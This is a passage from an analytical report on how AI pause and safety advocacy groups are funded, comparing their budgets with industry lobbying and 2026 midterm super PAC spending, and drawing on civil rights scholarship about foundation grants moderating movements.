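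O'Leary's question about shares in competitors was better than the question about Musk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended grants for Encode and the Midas Project, and Encode's came entirely from Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The fund publishes these recommendations, so finding them doesn't require a subpoena. They show that a donor to OpenAI's critics had a financial interest in one of its rivals, but not that he told them what to say.

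### Foreign money and official inquiries

In 2026 members of Congress began asking about foreign money in AI advocacy. In a letter dated 21 July, the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026) asked the Justice Department to examine whether AI campaigners were properly disclosing money connected to adversarial governments and complying with the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign principals to register. Senator Tom Cotton requested an investigation into alleged Chinese efforts to turn Americans against data centres, according to ICNL, an organisation that monitors laws on nonprofits. In his letter he cited nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, a Shanghai-based businessman.

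These letters asked for investigations but did not open any. The House Ways and Means Committee, however, is investigating groups allegedly linked to Singham. It wrote to The People's Forum, BreakThrough News and Tricontinental in May 2026, issued subpoenas in July and wrote to the three groups again on 13 October, according to ICNL's *Congressional Investigations*. The committee bases its authority on its responsibility for the tax code and tax-exempt organisations (House Ways and Means Committee, 2026).

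None of the three is an AI safety group, and no official inquiry is known to target a pause group. But the committee did ask in its subpoenas about fiscal sponsorships involving foreigners. Pause groups have used such arrangements, and Colbourn, who pays tax in Britain, gave to PauseAI US through one.

Some critics worry about foreign billionaires as well as foreign governments. amuseonx, in *Follow the Money*, cites an American Energy Institute report that foreign billionaires gave more than $39 million to organisations that oppose data centres, including the Sierra Club and 350.org. The grants it lists from the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss's foundation total about $1.4 million, less than 4 per cent of that sum. Its other large figures are the size of a foundation's whole climate portfolio and an intermediary's yearly revenue, neither of which measures spending on data centres.

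The newsletter also presents it as suspicious that a moratorium bill reached Congress 107 days after a coalition asked for one. Ordinary lobbying could equally explain this. None of the organisations the newsletter names as recipients of foreign money is a pause group.

Pause groups have foreign donors. Tallinn is Estonian, and PauseAI Global is itself a Dutch foundation. The registration law covers private foreigners as well as governments, but a gift does not normally make its recipient a foreign agent. The recipient must act at the foreigner's order or request, or under the foreigner's direction or control. Grant totals cannot show whether a recipient did so.

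A rival government would gain most from a halt that applied only to the United States. PauseAI wants an international agreement that would also bind China, so its demand would be a poor way to advance Chinese policy. A foreign state could still spread PauseAI's posts without the group's knowledge to stir up American politics, and this would not show up in any donor list.

### Groups that the industry pays for

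Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by AI firms and technology investors, says that a "vast force" wants to slow AI down. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Its sister nonprofit, Build American AI, does not disclose its donors, and some of the nonprofit's actions fit the definition of astroturfing better than anything known about PauseAI.

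An agency working for Build American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat. It also approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, who exposed the campaign in WIRED, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. Johnston found that a contractor paid by Build American AI was using AI-generated "journalists" to smear critics of the industry. Leading the Future said a vendor had used the service without its knowledge and that it had ended the arrangement.

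Lorenz and Johnston later linked Build American AI to two opposing accounts on X. One mocked "doomers", while the other, "John Doomer", posted violent messages in the style of an extreme activist. If the nonprofit or its contractors ran the second account, people on the industry's side were impersonating the movement they accuse of being fake. Lorenz received the influencer offer herself, but the evidence about the accounts needs more caution because Johnston has been in a legal dispute with OpenAI.

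In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee also questioned the industry. It asked OpenAI about Altman's personal investments and whether companies were diverting charitable money to raise the value of firms their executives hold shares in, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*.

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards, also conceals its donors. It passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to super PACs, which must normally disclose who funds them. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found that Build American AI and a group supporting the Trump administration's AI policy also concealed their donors, but that only Public First Action was giving such money to super PACs at the time.

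Public First Action's only publicly disclosed donor is Anthropic, which gave the group $20 million that it may not use to influence federal elections. Because an AI company is openly funding a campaign about the rules it will have to follow, the charge of regulatory capture has a much firmer basis here than against PauseAI. The funding doesn't prove the charge, because a company can sincerely want a rule that also benefits it.

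## The claim that grants make movements more moderate

Many sociologists and left-wing activists worry that grants make movements more moderate. They argue that foundations reward groups that are already moderate and steer the others towards lawsuits, conferences and reports, a process sociologists call channelling. Most of the evidence comes from the American civil rights movement, where researchers can compare grants and protests over decades. By contrast, opponents who blame rich donors for AI protests assume that money makes movements louder.

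Grants can make a movement more moderate without changing any group's views. Suppose a militant group and a moderate group each spend $100,000 a year, and a foundation then gives the moderate group another $800,000 a year. The militant group's share of the movement's spending falls from a half to a tenth, though it is as militant as before. The evidence is thinner for the stronger claim that grants change the groups that receive them.

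### Whether the protests or the grants came first

In the 1970s the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued that professional organisations with outside funding accounted for much of the protest of the 1960s. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued nearly the opposite in 1977, that poor people won concessions by causing disruption and that the organisations they built afterwards made them less disruptive.

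Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert examined the dispute in 1986 by comparing newspaper records of the movement's activity with data on its funding. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of university lecture slides, they found that the protests came before the outside money, so grants cannot have started the movement. Funders favoured moderate organisations, especially after the mid-1960s, and cut their support after 1973, once disruption had declined. Jenkins and Eckert concluded that the money had channelled organisations towards moderation.

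They also found evidence against the strongest form of the theory. Some funders gave to organisations they knew to be militant, apparently to support them rather than co-opt them. The money did not seem to distract the movement from Black Power's more militant agenda.

The order of events is good evidence that donors don't create protest, but it doesn't show whether they weaken it. A foundation that starts funding a movement late can still decide which organisations survive. Protest declined before the grants did, which could mean that the grants had helped to calm the movement or that foundations were slow to notice it had calmed down.

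Jacobin's *How Local Civil Rights Protests Produced an Increase in War on Poverty* (2020) reported a finding by three social scientists that counties where the civil rights movement was active received almost 50 per cent more War on Poverty spending than other counties. This supports Piven and Cloward's view that disruption wins concessions. But most of that money was for public programmes, so the finding is weak evidence of how grants affect activist groups.

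### How radicals affected moderates' income

In a 1984 article and a 1988 book, Herbert Haines asked whether radical groups had cost moderate ones money. He called the help or harm that radicals bring to moderates a radical flank effect. Radicals can cause a backlash against the whole movement, or make moderates look like the people to negotiate with.

Haines collected figures for 1952 to 1970 on seven organisations' outside income, which included gifts from individuals, churches, unions, foundations and companies, as well as government money. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, lists them in his order, from moderate to radical:

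1. the National Urban League
2. the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP)
3. the Legal Defense and Educational Fund, which began as the NAACP's legal arm
4. the Southern Regional Council
5. the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, led by Martin Luther King
6. the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), which pioneered the Freedom Rides against segregated buses
7. the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), whose young members led many sit-ins and voter registration drives

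The moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total income rose sharply in the 1960s. The income of CORE and SNCC generally fell after 1965. The Urban League, the most moderate of the seven groups, was by far the richest. In the lecture slides, the scale on a chart of all seven groups' yearly funding goes up to $16 million, while the scale on a chart without the League goes up to only $3.5 million.

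Haines concluded that the radicals had helped to increase the moderates' income. Morgan was less sure, because he had estimated or lacked 46 per cent of the income figures. He also thought that the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims had made moderates more acceptable, but had no income data for either group. The figures are therefore better evidence of the general trend than of any one group's income. They can't show how much of the increase the radicals caused, since television coverage and the movement's own victories could also have attracted donors.

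CORE and SNCC lost income around the time both turned towards Black Power. If Haines is right, radicals can increase funding for their movement as a whole and still be short of money themselves.

### The NAACP and the Garland Fund

*The Price of Civil Rights* (Francis, 2019) makes the best-documented case that a funder changed a group's agenda. Megan Ming Francis, a political scientist, calls it movement capture when private funders use their money to influence the decisions of civil rights organisations. She studied the American Fund for Public Service, known as the Garland Fund after Charles Garland. Garland had at first refused his million-dollar inheritance because he objected to capitalism, and in 1922 he told the fund's directors not to "control the policy of any group or individual entrusted with this money".

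The NAACP's main concern at the time was lynching and other mob violence. Francis traces how the fund's money came to pay for something else:

1. In 1922 and 1923 the fund gave the NAACP about $3,400 to publicise a bill against lynching.
2. In May 1929 the fund stopped accepting applications. Its board members would now propose the projects themselves.
3. In October 1929 a committee of the board proposed spending about $300,000 on equal rights in schools, voting, railways and juries. It set aside $10,000 for work on lynching, the smallest item in its budget.
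4. In March 1930 Morris Ernst, the fund's treasurer, pressed Walter White of the NAACP for a cheaper plan. White stalled, asked Ernst to tell him "specifically what you want", and sent a draft in which he claimed "no pride of authorship".
5. The board then voted 6 to 5 to give $100,000 for lawsuits over education, segregated railway cars, juries and housing. The plan no longer included a campaign against racial violence.
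6. The Depression shrank the fund's assets, and it approved only $10,000 of a later, smaller budget. In 1934 the NAACP's lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, decided to concentrate on education.

The school lawsuits led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court decision against segregated schools. Francis thinks this would never have happened without the fund.

She also read the minutes of about 320 NAACP board meetings from 1911 to 1940 and counted mentions of labour, education, voting and racial violence. Violence came up most often every year up to 1931, and then education overtook it. The count is good evidence that the agenda changed, but not of who changed it, since a board paying for school lawsuits will naturally talk about schools. White's letters are better evidence that he was complying with Ernst's wishes.

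Other scholars think the NAACP chose education strategically, because it could find money for that cause. They can point to James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader who was also on the Garland Fund's board and on the committee that drew up the plan. In 1924 he had suggested helping Black schools get a fair share of public money, though he put this last of five proposals and fighting lynching first. Houston, who made the final decision to focus on education, also worked for the NAACP.

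Francis replies that this reading ignores how little power Black leaders had over white funders. Before the Garland Fund, no foundation and no donor of $1,000 or more had supported the NAACP. The fund also held three of the five seats on the joint committee that oversaw the grant. Francis later debated the question with the legal historian John Fabian Witt in "Movement Capture or Movement Strategy?" (*Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund*, 2020).

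The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because a group can choose sensibly among options that a funder has narrowed. Johnson and White probably did the best they could with the money available. But they would have asked for something different if the fund had still been taking applications in 1930.

It is less clear that the Garland Fund made the NAACP more moderate. Garland wanted to destroy capitalism, and the committee described its plan as "revolutionary". Francis considers the campaign against lynching more radical than the one to desegregate schools, but she accepts that desegregation was also a radical aim. Her evidence better supports the claim that funders can redirect a group than the claim that they always make it more moderate.

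### The left's case against foundation money

INCITE!, a network of radical feminists of colour, published the essay collection *The Revolution Will Not Be Funded* in 2007. Its contributors describe a "non-profit industrial complex", in which activists become employees, compete for grants and answer to foundations instead of the people they organise. In 2004 the Ford Foundation had offered INCITE! a large grant, then withdrawn the offer because the group had publicly supported the Palestinian liberation struggle.

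Robert Allen argued in 1969 that the Ford Foundation had used grants to tame CORE and turn it from Black Power towards Black capitalism. Haines's figures fit this account, since CORE's income was falling after 1965, which would have made it harder to turn down a rich foundation.

Marshall (2015) argues in *Black Liberation and the Foundations of Social Control* that the big foundations promoted gradual reforms to protect the wealthy interests that dominated their boards. This may describe some trustees well, but it doesn't easily explain why some funders knowingly supported militants. One could assume that those grants were also secretly meant to control the militants, but then no grant could count as evidence against the theory.

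The essays are useful testimony because activists know things about dealing with funders that don't appear in tax returns. But people who felt betrayed by a foundation are more likely to write them than people who took the money and carried on. The collection also can't show what would have happened to the same groups without grants, and some would probably have closed.

SNCC's leaders accepted foundation money even though they knew it might make the group more moderate. In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration encouraged civil rights groups to register voters, and foundations paid for the work through the Voter Education Project. Some activists suspected the aim was to move them away from street protests. James Forman, who led SNCC's staff, later called the project a "tax dodge" for foundations friendly to the Democratic Party, according to *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights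 Movement*. He still thought SNCC was right to accept the money, because its workers used it to expose the denial of the vote in rural areas where repression was worst. In this case the funders' project was compatible with the group's confrontational aims.

### How a grant can change a group

Funders may affect a movement most when they choose which applicants to fund. In the late 1960s the Ford Foundation preferred established organisations that worked on education and law, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Greater Diversity News' *Funding a Social Movement* reports that the foundation supported dozens of civil rights groups but gave by far the largest grants to two organisations. Other groups could see what kind of work attracted money, and a new organiser who wanted a salary had a reason to start something similar.

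Paid staff can also change how a group works. Suzanne Staggenborg studied American pro-choice organisations over time and found that professional activists tended to introduce formal membership lists, voting rules and governing structures. These helped organisations survive bad periods and form coalitions, but the organisations also moved towards more conventional tactics. PauseAI Global made a similar change when it moved from volunteers to a paid team. A volunteer who blocks a road mostly risks her own arrest, but an organisation with a payroll that does the same also risks its insurance, bank account and employees' jobs.

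Funders' reporting rules affect how staff spend their time. In *Dealing with Funders*, Ben Chin recalls learning the word "deliverable" in his first week as a full-time organiser. A national campaign was giving his group a few thousand dollars a month to work on immigration reform. In return, it wanted the group to hold a press conference at a senator's office, put volunteers on bridges with signs such as "Immigrants Mow Our Lawns", and then submit reports. These tactics weren't especially moderate, but the group was carrying out someone else's plan. A group that has to report on events and press coverage will also tend to neglect work that is hard to count, such as getting to know its members.

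Self-censorship before the next grant application is the hardest effect to prove because it rarely leaves a record. Walter White's correspondence is an exception because he wrote down his reluctance. In other cases, researchers would need to compare a group's private plans with its applications, or ask former staff which ideas they had dropped.

All four effects can also help a movement. Formal rules stop a founder from running a group as his private property, and reports can reveal fraud. According to the lecture slides, neither side clearly won the long debate over Piven and Cloward's book. Organisations do make movements more moderate, but they also sometimes help them win, depending on the movement and the organisation.

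### A fund that pays for disruption

The Climate Emergency Fund, an American charity that finances disruptive, nonviolent climate protest, is the clearest counterexample to channelling. Aileen Getty, an heiress to an oil fortune, co-founded it in 2019 with $600,000, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Its grantees have included Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, whose members threw soup over the glass protecting Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* in 2022.

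In 2025 it made 47 grants to 40 groups, averaging about $87,000. Among them were Ugandan students fighting an oil pipeline, an Australian group that sends kayaks towards a coal port, and Climate Defiance, which confronts American politicians in public. The figures below come from Climate Emergency Fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026):

| | 2024 (audited) | 2025 (unaudited) |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $5.51 million | $4.64 million |
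| Grants | $4.32 million | $4.10 million |
| Total spending | $5.42 million | $5.18 million |
| Assets at year end | $2.58 million | $1.38 million |

The fund's own finances are insecure. Contributions fell by about 16 per cent, it spent roughly $500,000 more than it took in, and its remaining assets would cover about three months of spending.

The fund has to obey the rules for 501(c)(3) charities, although some of its grantees break the law. It says its lawyers make sure that everything it pays for meets those rules, and it checks that applicants are nonviolent. It doesn't take part in protests or direct them. Its grants generally pay for banners, travel, training, insurance, bookkeeping and sometimes staff. Donors appear to get a tax deduction for supporting groups whose members get arrested because the charity finances the organisation and the activists decide separately whether to break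 the law.

The drawback is that the fund has little control over what happens. Ezzy said the fund didn't know about the soup protest in advance. She also regretted the lack of a "collaborative design process", although that would have given the fund more of the influence that Francis criticises.

Some of the fund's founders criticized it. Getty publicly applauded the Van Gogh protest in 2022, but she and Ezzy left the board in 2023. Getty said that when the fund began to focus on particular kinds of activism, it "just didn't align with my values". Solomons reported in *XR and Just Stop Oil millionaire donor* that Neilson called the protesters "performative" and said they were "not accomplishing anything".

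Conservatives accused the fund of bankrolling extremists. *Hollywood Stars Put Big Money Behind Climate Activists*, a blog's repost of a Washington Free Beacon report, says the fund provided "nearly all" of Climate Defiance's money, but the report's own figures show a smaller share. In 2024 the fund gave $250,000 to the group's political arm and $243,292 to its charitable arm, more than half of their combined grant revenue, which is still heavy reliance on one donor. Climate Defiance and Just Stop Oil each got about 90 per cent of their first year's money from the fund, and about half of their second year's.

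The fund also accepts anonymous gifts, and says the number of donations listed as anonymous rose by 5,000 per cent in 2025. It doesn't give the original number, so this could mean a rise from two gifts to about a hundred. Donors may have good reasons to stay anonymous, but their anonymity makes it easier for opponents to claim that someone sinister is behind the protests.

Just Stop Oil depended heavily on this one funder and remained disruptive, which is strong evidence that reliance on a donor doesn't always make a group milder. The fund wanted disruption, so the group had to be disruptive to please it. The fund's founders who preferred gentler methods left, and the activists continued their disruptive protests.

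One such fund does not show that philanthropy in general supports disruption. Climate Emergency Fund's *Annual Report 2023* cites figures from the research group ClimateWorks showing that only 1 per cent of European foundation giving went to grassroots and movement building, and disruptive protest received a fraction of that. The fund uses the figure to ask for money, but the figure also supports the milder version of the channelling thesis, in which most donors pick other groups.

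Movements can also become quieter for reasons other than money. *Where Are the Climate Protests?* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that Liberty, a human rights group, blames the shortage of climate protests in Britain on new laws, including a ban on "cumulative disruption". Someone who looked only at grants could easily mistake the effects of these laws for those of philanthropy.

### What this predicts for AI groups

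The civil rights studies suggest several things to expect of AI groups:

| Finding | Prediction for AI groups | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Grants follow protest | Foundations arrive after the groups have formed and leave when protest fades | PauseAI began protesting in 2023, and its first known large foundation grant came in 2025 |
| Funders prefer moderates | Research and lobbying groups receive much more than protest groups | True of the largest funder |
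| Radicals raise moderates' income | Stop AI's blockades help PauseAI and policy groups to raise money, but not Stop AI | Unclear, because AI safety funding has been growing anyway |
| Funders have most influence over new or insolvent groups | PauseAI Global and PauseAI UK were most exposed in mid-2026 | Both were close to running out of money |

The third prediction would be the hardest to test. PauseAI Global received its largest grant after Stop AI had blockaded OpenAI, but also after PauseAI had hired staff and AI companies had disclosed serious accidents. A better test would be whether donors say they support PauseAI because they want an alternative to Stop AI.

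Francis also reports that the Garland Fund gained much more control once it stopped taking applications and began designing projects, so a similar shift at another funder is an early warning sign. Coefficient Giving took a step in that direction when it closed its call for governance proposals. The change may lead to better grants, but the funder's staff will have more say over what the field works on. This will affect pause groups less than policy groups, since Coefficient Giving isn't known to fund pause groups.

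The comparison with civil rights is weak. The foundations of the 1960s had wealthy white trustees, many of whom had little to gain from Black Power. Some donors to pause groups fear AI as much as the activists do, and Greg Colbourn already wanted a global moratorium when he first gave money to PauseAI. Francis says capture can happen without a racial divide between funder and grantee, but much of her explanation for the NAACP's weak position depends on that divide.

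A pause group also has one main demand, so a funder can't easily move it to a different cause the way the Garland Fund moved the NAACP from lynching to schools. A funder could more easily change the group's methods, by paying for briefings but not marches. Donors could also keep a group's focus narrower than its members want. If donors worried about extinction paid PauseAI Australia's bills, the group might avoid campaigning about jobs, even though many of its new members care more about problems with AI other than extinction. This would be capture, but it wouldn't make the group more moderate.

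The civil rights comparison probably understates donors' power over AI activist groups in one respect. Black churches and the NAACP's paying members supported the civil rights movement before most foundations took an interest. Pause groups have much smaller memberships to rely on if they lose grants.

No known fund supports AI protest the way the Climate Emergency Fund supports climate protest. The closest thing is that fund's own 2026 plan to target data centres powered by fossil fuels, a fight it believes will start the next mass climate movement. A pause group could probably get some of this money by campaigning about emissions, but it would then be changing its subject to suit a funder.

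## How the money compares with the industry's

Pause groups have far less money than either the AI industry or the rest of the AI safety movement. PauseAI Global, PauseAI US and PauseAI UK together need roughly $900,000 a year, which Meta spends on federal lobbying in about two weeks. The wider movement is rich, and its philanthropies gave away about four times as much in 2025 as Washington lobbyists earned from work on AI. In the 2026 midterm elections, a campaign network that wants stricter AI rules may have outspent the one that wants lighter rules, although part of the stricter network's money came from an AI company and its staff.

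The $900,000 combines PauseAI Global's minimum budget of $300,000, PauseAI US's projected $440,000 and PauseAI UK's £100,000. It leaves out Stop AI, which publishes no accounts, and the French chapter, which funds itself.

### Pause groups and the rest of the safety movement

PauseAI Global says it spent less than $600,000 between 2023 and mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute spent $46.2 million in 2025 alone, 77 times that amount.

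That ratio compares one year at the institute with three at PauseAI Global. The institute's spending was more than 230 times PauseAI Global's annual average. But $26.7 million of it was grants to other organisations, apparently including PauseAI Global, so adding the institute's budget to its grantees' budgets counts that money twice. Without the grants, the institute spent about $19.5 million on its own work, nearly 100 times PauseAI Global's annual average.

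Research groups can also have far more money than pause groups. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving gave $22,732,096 in general support to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI's progress, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. That is 38 times what PauseAI Global spent in about three years, though Epoch's list does not say how long the grant is meant to last. Coefficient Giving's listed gifts to Epoch since 2022 total about $47.8 million.

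Adding up Coefficient Giving's grants would overstate the strength of an anti-AI lobby, because the total includes money for Epoch, which does not lobby, takes no position on AI policy and says its staff disagree about whether advancing AI is good for the world. Epoch developed a mathematics benchmark with OpenAI and holds some AI shares. Much of the money from safety funders therefore goes to work that neither aims to slow AI down nor does so.

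Research groups receive more than protest groups in large part because of the size and preferences of a single funder, Coefficient Giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, recommended $1,497,000 for the protest group PauseAI Global, more than twice the $646,000 that the research group Epoch lists from the fund in 2026.

### Federal lobbying

American companies must report their federal lobbying costs every quarter. The April to June figures below come from *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Tech Oversight, another campaign group, reproduces Issue One's figures for January to March.

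| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | Half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $6.0 million | $13.1 million |
| Alphabet, including Google | $4.1 million | $5.3 million | $9.4 million |
| Microsoft | $2.6 million | $3.0 million | $5.6 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $2.0 million | $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | $2.2 million |
| Total | $16.4 million | $17.5 million | $33.9 million |

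(Rounding makes some rows and columns differ slightly from their totals.)

Google's lobbying figure depends on which filings one counts, because several Alphabet subsidiaries file separately. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported $2.9 million for Google in the first quarter, while Fortune (2026) reported $4.13 million for Alphabet.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI investments, spends less on lobbying. It spent $1.3 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and $660,000 in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project. Its founders put far more money into elections.

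The AI developers' spending on lobbying kept growing in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Meta still spent the most among the large technology companies, at $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

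PauseAI US's budget allows at most $88,000 a year for lobbying, an amount Meta would spend in about 32 hours at its second-quarter rate. The five companies in the table spent about 770 times the group's half-year limit of $44,000 over six months. This is the closest comparison available because it covers the same activity in the same country. PauseAI US had one employee lobbying in Washington in late 2024. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for the five companies and the chipmaker Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026.

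The 770 still overstates the gap on AI policy, because companies also lobby on subjects such as child safety and digital currency, and their reports don't break down spending by subject. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) finds that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, but that total presumably includes payments from clients that merely use AI or worry about it.

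Even the filings aren't fully comparable. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts third-quarter lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, while Infobae added up the amounts in the filings and got $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to Nvidia using the tax code's definition of lobbying, while the other two use the lobbying law's. The $1.7 million gap is nearly twice what the three pause groups need in a year.

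### Money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the November 2026 elections. Each network also has a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules that override stricter state laws, launched in August 2025. It raised $50.3 million that year, according to NOTUS, and another $25 million from January to March 2026, according to an FEC filing (2026). Nearly all of the money came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million.

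In April the network announced a much larger total, saying that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its super PACs had disclosed roughly half of that. Some of the rest may have gone to its nonprofit, Build American AI, but some was only promised. Brockman had planned to give another $25 million but backed out after OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

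Public First, the rival network, supports candidates who favour stricter rules. Its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, claimed in June to have raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Apart from Anthropic's $20 million, which may not go to federal elections, the sources of that money are unknown.

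Public First's lead super PAC, whose donors are public, had raised $4.91 million by 30 September, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million and five other Anthropic employees gave about $2.15 million, which together made up 64 per cent of the money. A Google DeepMind employee gave $250,000.

Meta built its own committees for state elections. It had put $65 million into two of them by February 2026, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). The committees had spent far less by the summer. An unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), found $1.9 million of spending up to 22 June, and The Texas Tribune (2026) had already traced more than $1.2 million to state primaries in Texas.

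The table compares the networks. Most of its figures from election filings come from the *Leading the Future* and *Public First* pages of a tracker by the publication Citation Needed.

| Network | Raised | Election spending in federal filings | Wider count of spending | Main donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | About $75.8 million by its super PACs, to November 2026 | $37.3 million, to late November | At least $54 million | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans |
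| Public First | Over $80 million claimed by its nonprofit, to June 2026 | $23.3 million, to 22 October | Over $63 million, its own figure | Mostly undisclosed; Anthropic and its staff |
| Meta's committees | $65 million, to February 2026 | $1.9 million, to 22 June (unsigned tracker, which may include state races) | Unknown | Meta |

Citation Needed gives a higher total for Leading the Future's receipts, $80.8 million, but that figure seems to include a $5 million transfer between two of the group's committees twice.

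Leading the Future spent more than Public First according to the filings, but less according to the wider counts in NDTV Profit's article. The filings cover advertising and other spending that openly supports or opposes federal candidates. They omit salaries, advertisements about an issue and spending on state races, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Florida's new governor.

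Public First's own figure needs more caution because nobody outside the group has audited it. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays a TechCrunch report. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculates from federal records that the two networks together spent $50.7 million on primaries. Public First's share was therefore about $23.3 million, which is also the total the filings showed for it on 22 October. The other $40 million in Public First's figure must have been late spending or a kind of spending that these filings omit. It included a $3 million transfer to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the author of California's AI safety law.

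A smaller committee, Guardrails Alliance, had nearly $400,000 on hand in the summer, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). By the election it had spent more than $1 million opposing two candidates, both of whom lost. That spending was more than a year's budget for the three pause groups.

Pause groups are not known to have spent anything on candidates, and PauseAI US, as a 501(c)(3) charity, is barred from doing so. Public First, which campaigns for regulation, isn't their proxy, and NDTV Profit describes both networks as "unabashed promoters of AI". No large committee supported stopping frontier development.

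### Why the ratios mislead

A super PAC can buy advertisements against a named candidate, but a charity can't, though it can pay for protests or studies. Adding their money into one total for "the safety side" hides this difference.

Anthropic is harder to place because its lobbying is counted in the industry's total above, while its $20 million gift is counted on the side that wants regulation. Lobbying reports list the subjects a company raised but not the positions it took. In the third quarter Anthropic listed export controls and a bill to make data centres, instead of households, pay certain electricity costs, and a company could lobby for or against either. Moving all of Anthropic's lobbying to the other side would cut the five companies' half-year total from $33.9 million to about $30.4 million, including Meta's $13.1 million.

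The ban on using Anthropic's gift in elections also limits election spending less than it appears to, because the gift can cover other costs and free other donors' money for elections. Suppose Public First Action needs $15 million for staff, polling and lobbying, and its other donors have given $60 million. Without Anthropic, $45 million would be left for elections. If Anthropic's $20 million covers those costs, the other donors' $60 million could all go to elections. The $15 million is hypothetical, but the same effect occurs whenever a group has costs that a restricted gift can cover.

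Opponents of a law also need less money than its supporters. A bill has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a veto, and Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A lobby trying to block a bill can concentrate on a few senators. This is a large disadvantage for pause groups, which want far more than disclosure rules.

Some industry influence doesn't appear in the spending that companies must report, and no grassroots lobbying budget could buy the equivalent. Issue One notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Marc Andreessen and the heads of Nvidia and Oracle were appointed to the White House's AI advisory council.

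Spending also had less effect on the midterms than the totals suggest. The networks' most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York, where Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Bores lost. Leading the Future then spent roughly $5 million on a Senate candidate in heavily Republican South Carolina, and she lost too. Overall, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. The campaign finance experts he interviewed thought the industry had noticed how unpopular it was.

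Public opinion may have mattered more than any of these budgets. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said they expected AI to do society more harm than good. Forty-three cities also voted to restrict data centres. Pause groups may benefit from this mood, though they did not create most of it.

### What volunteers' time is worth

Budgets omit most of the PauseAI federation's resources. The estimate below values a year of its volunteers' work at the cost of hiring people to do it. Only a few of the inputs come from PauseAI.

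| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active volunteers | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Hours a week each | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Hours in a 48-week year | 9,600 | 43,200 | 192,000 |
| Value of an hour | $17 | $25 | $35 |
| Value of the year | About $160,000 | About $1.1 million | About $6.7 million |

The low case takes the 100 registered volunteers PauseAI had in late 2024 and values their time at roughly the Dutch minimum wage. The middle case assumes about twenty active people in each of fifteen national groups, paid at the rate for a junior office job. The high case assumes that half of the 2,000 members PauseAI had in 2024 work four hours a week and have professional skills. This is very generous, because most members of any organisation do little, and handing out flyers is not worth a professional's hourly rate.

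The middle case seems the most plausible, since PauseAI has grown since 2024 and some volunteers do far more than three hours. Someone working full-time without pay, as Fournes did for two years, contributes as many hours as about thirteen of the table's ordinary volunteers. In the middle case, volunteers' time is worth nearly four times PauseAI Global's minimum budget. The number of volunteers is the weakest input, because it varies tenfold between the low and high cases while the hourly value only doubles. A published count of people active in a given month would therefore improve the estimate more than a more precise hourly value.

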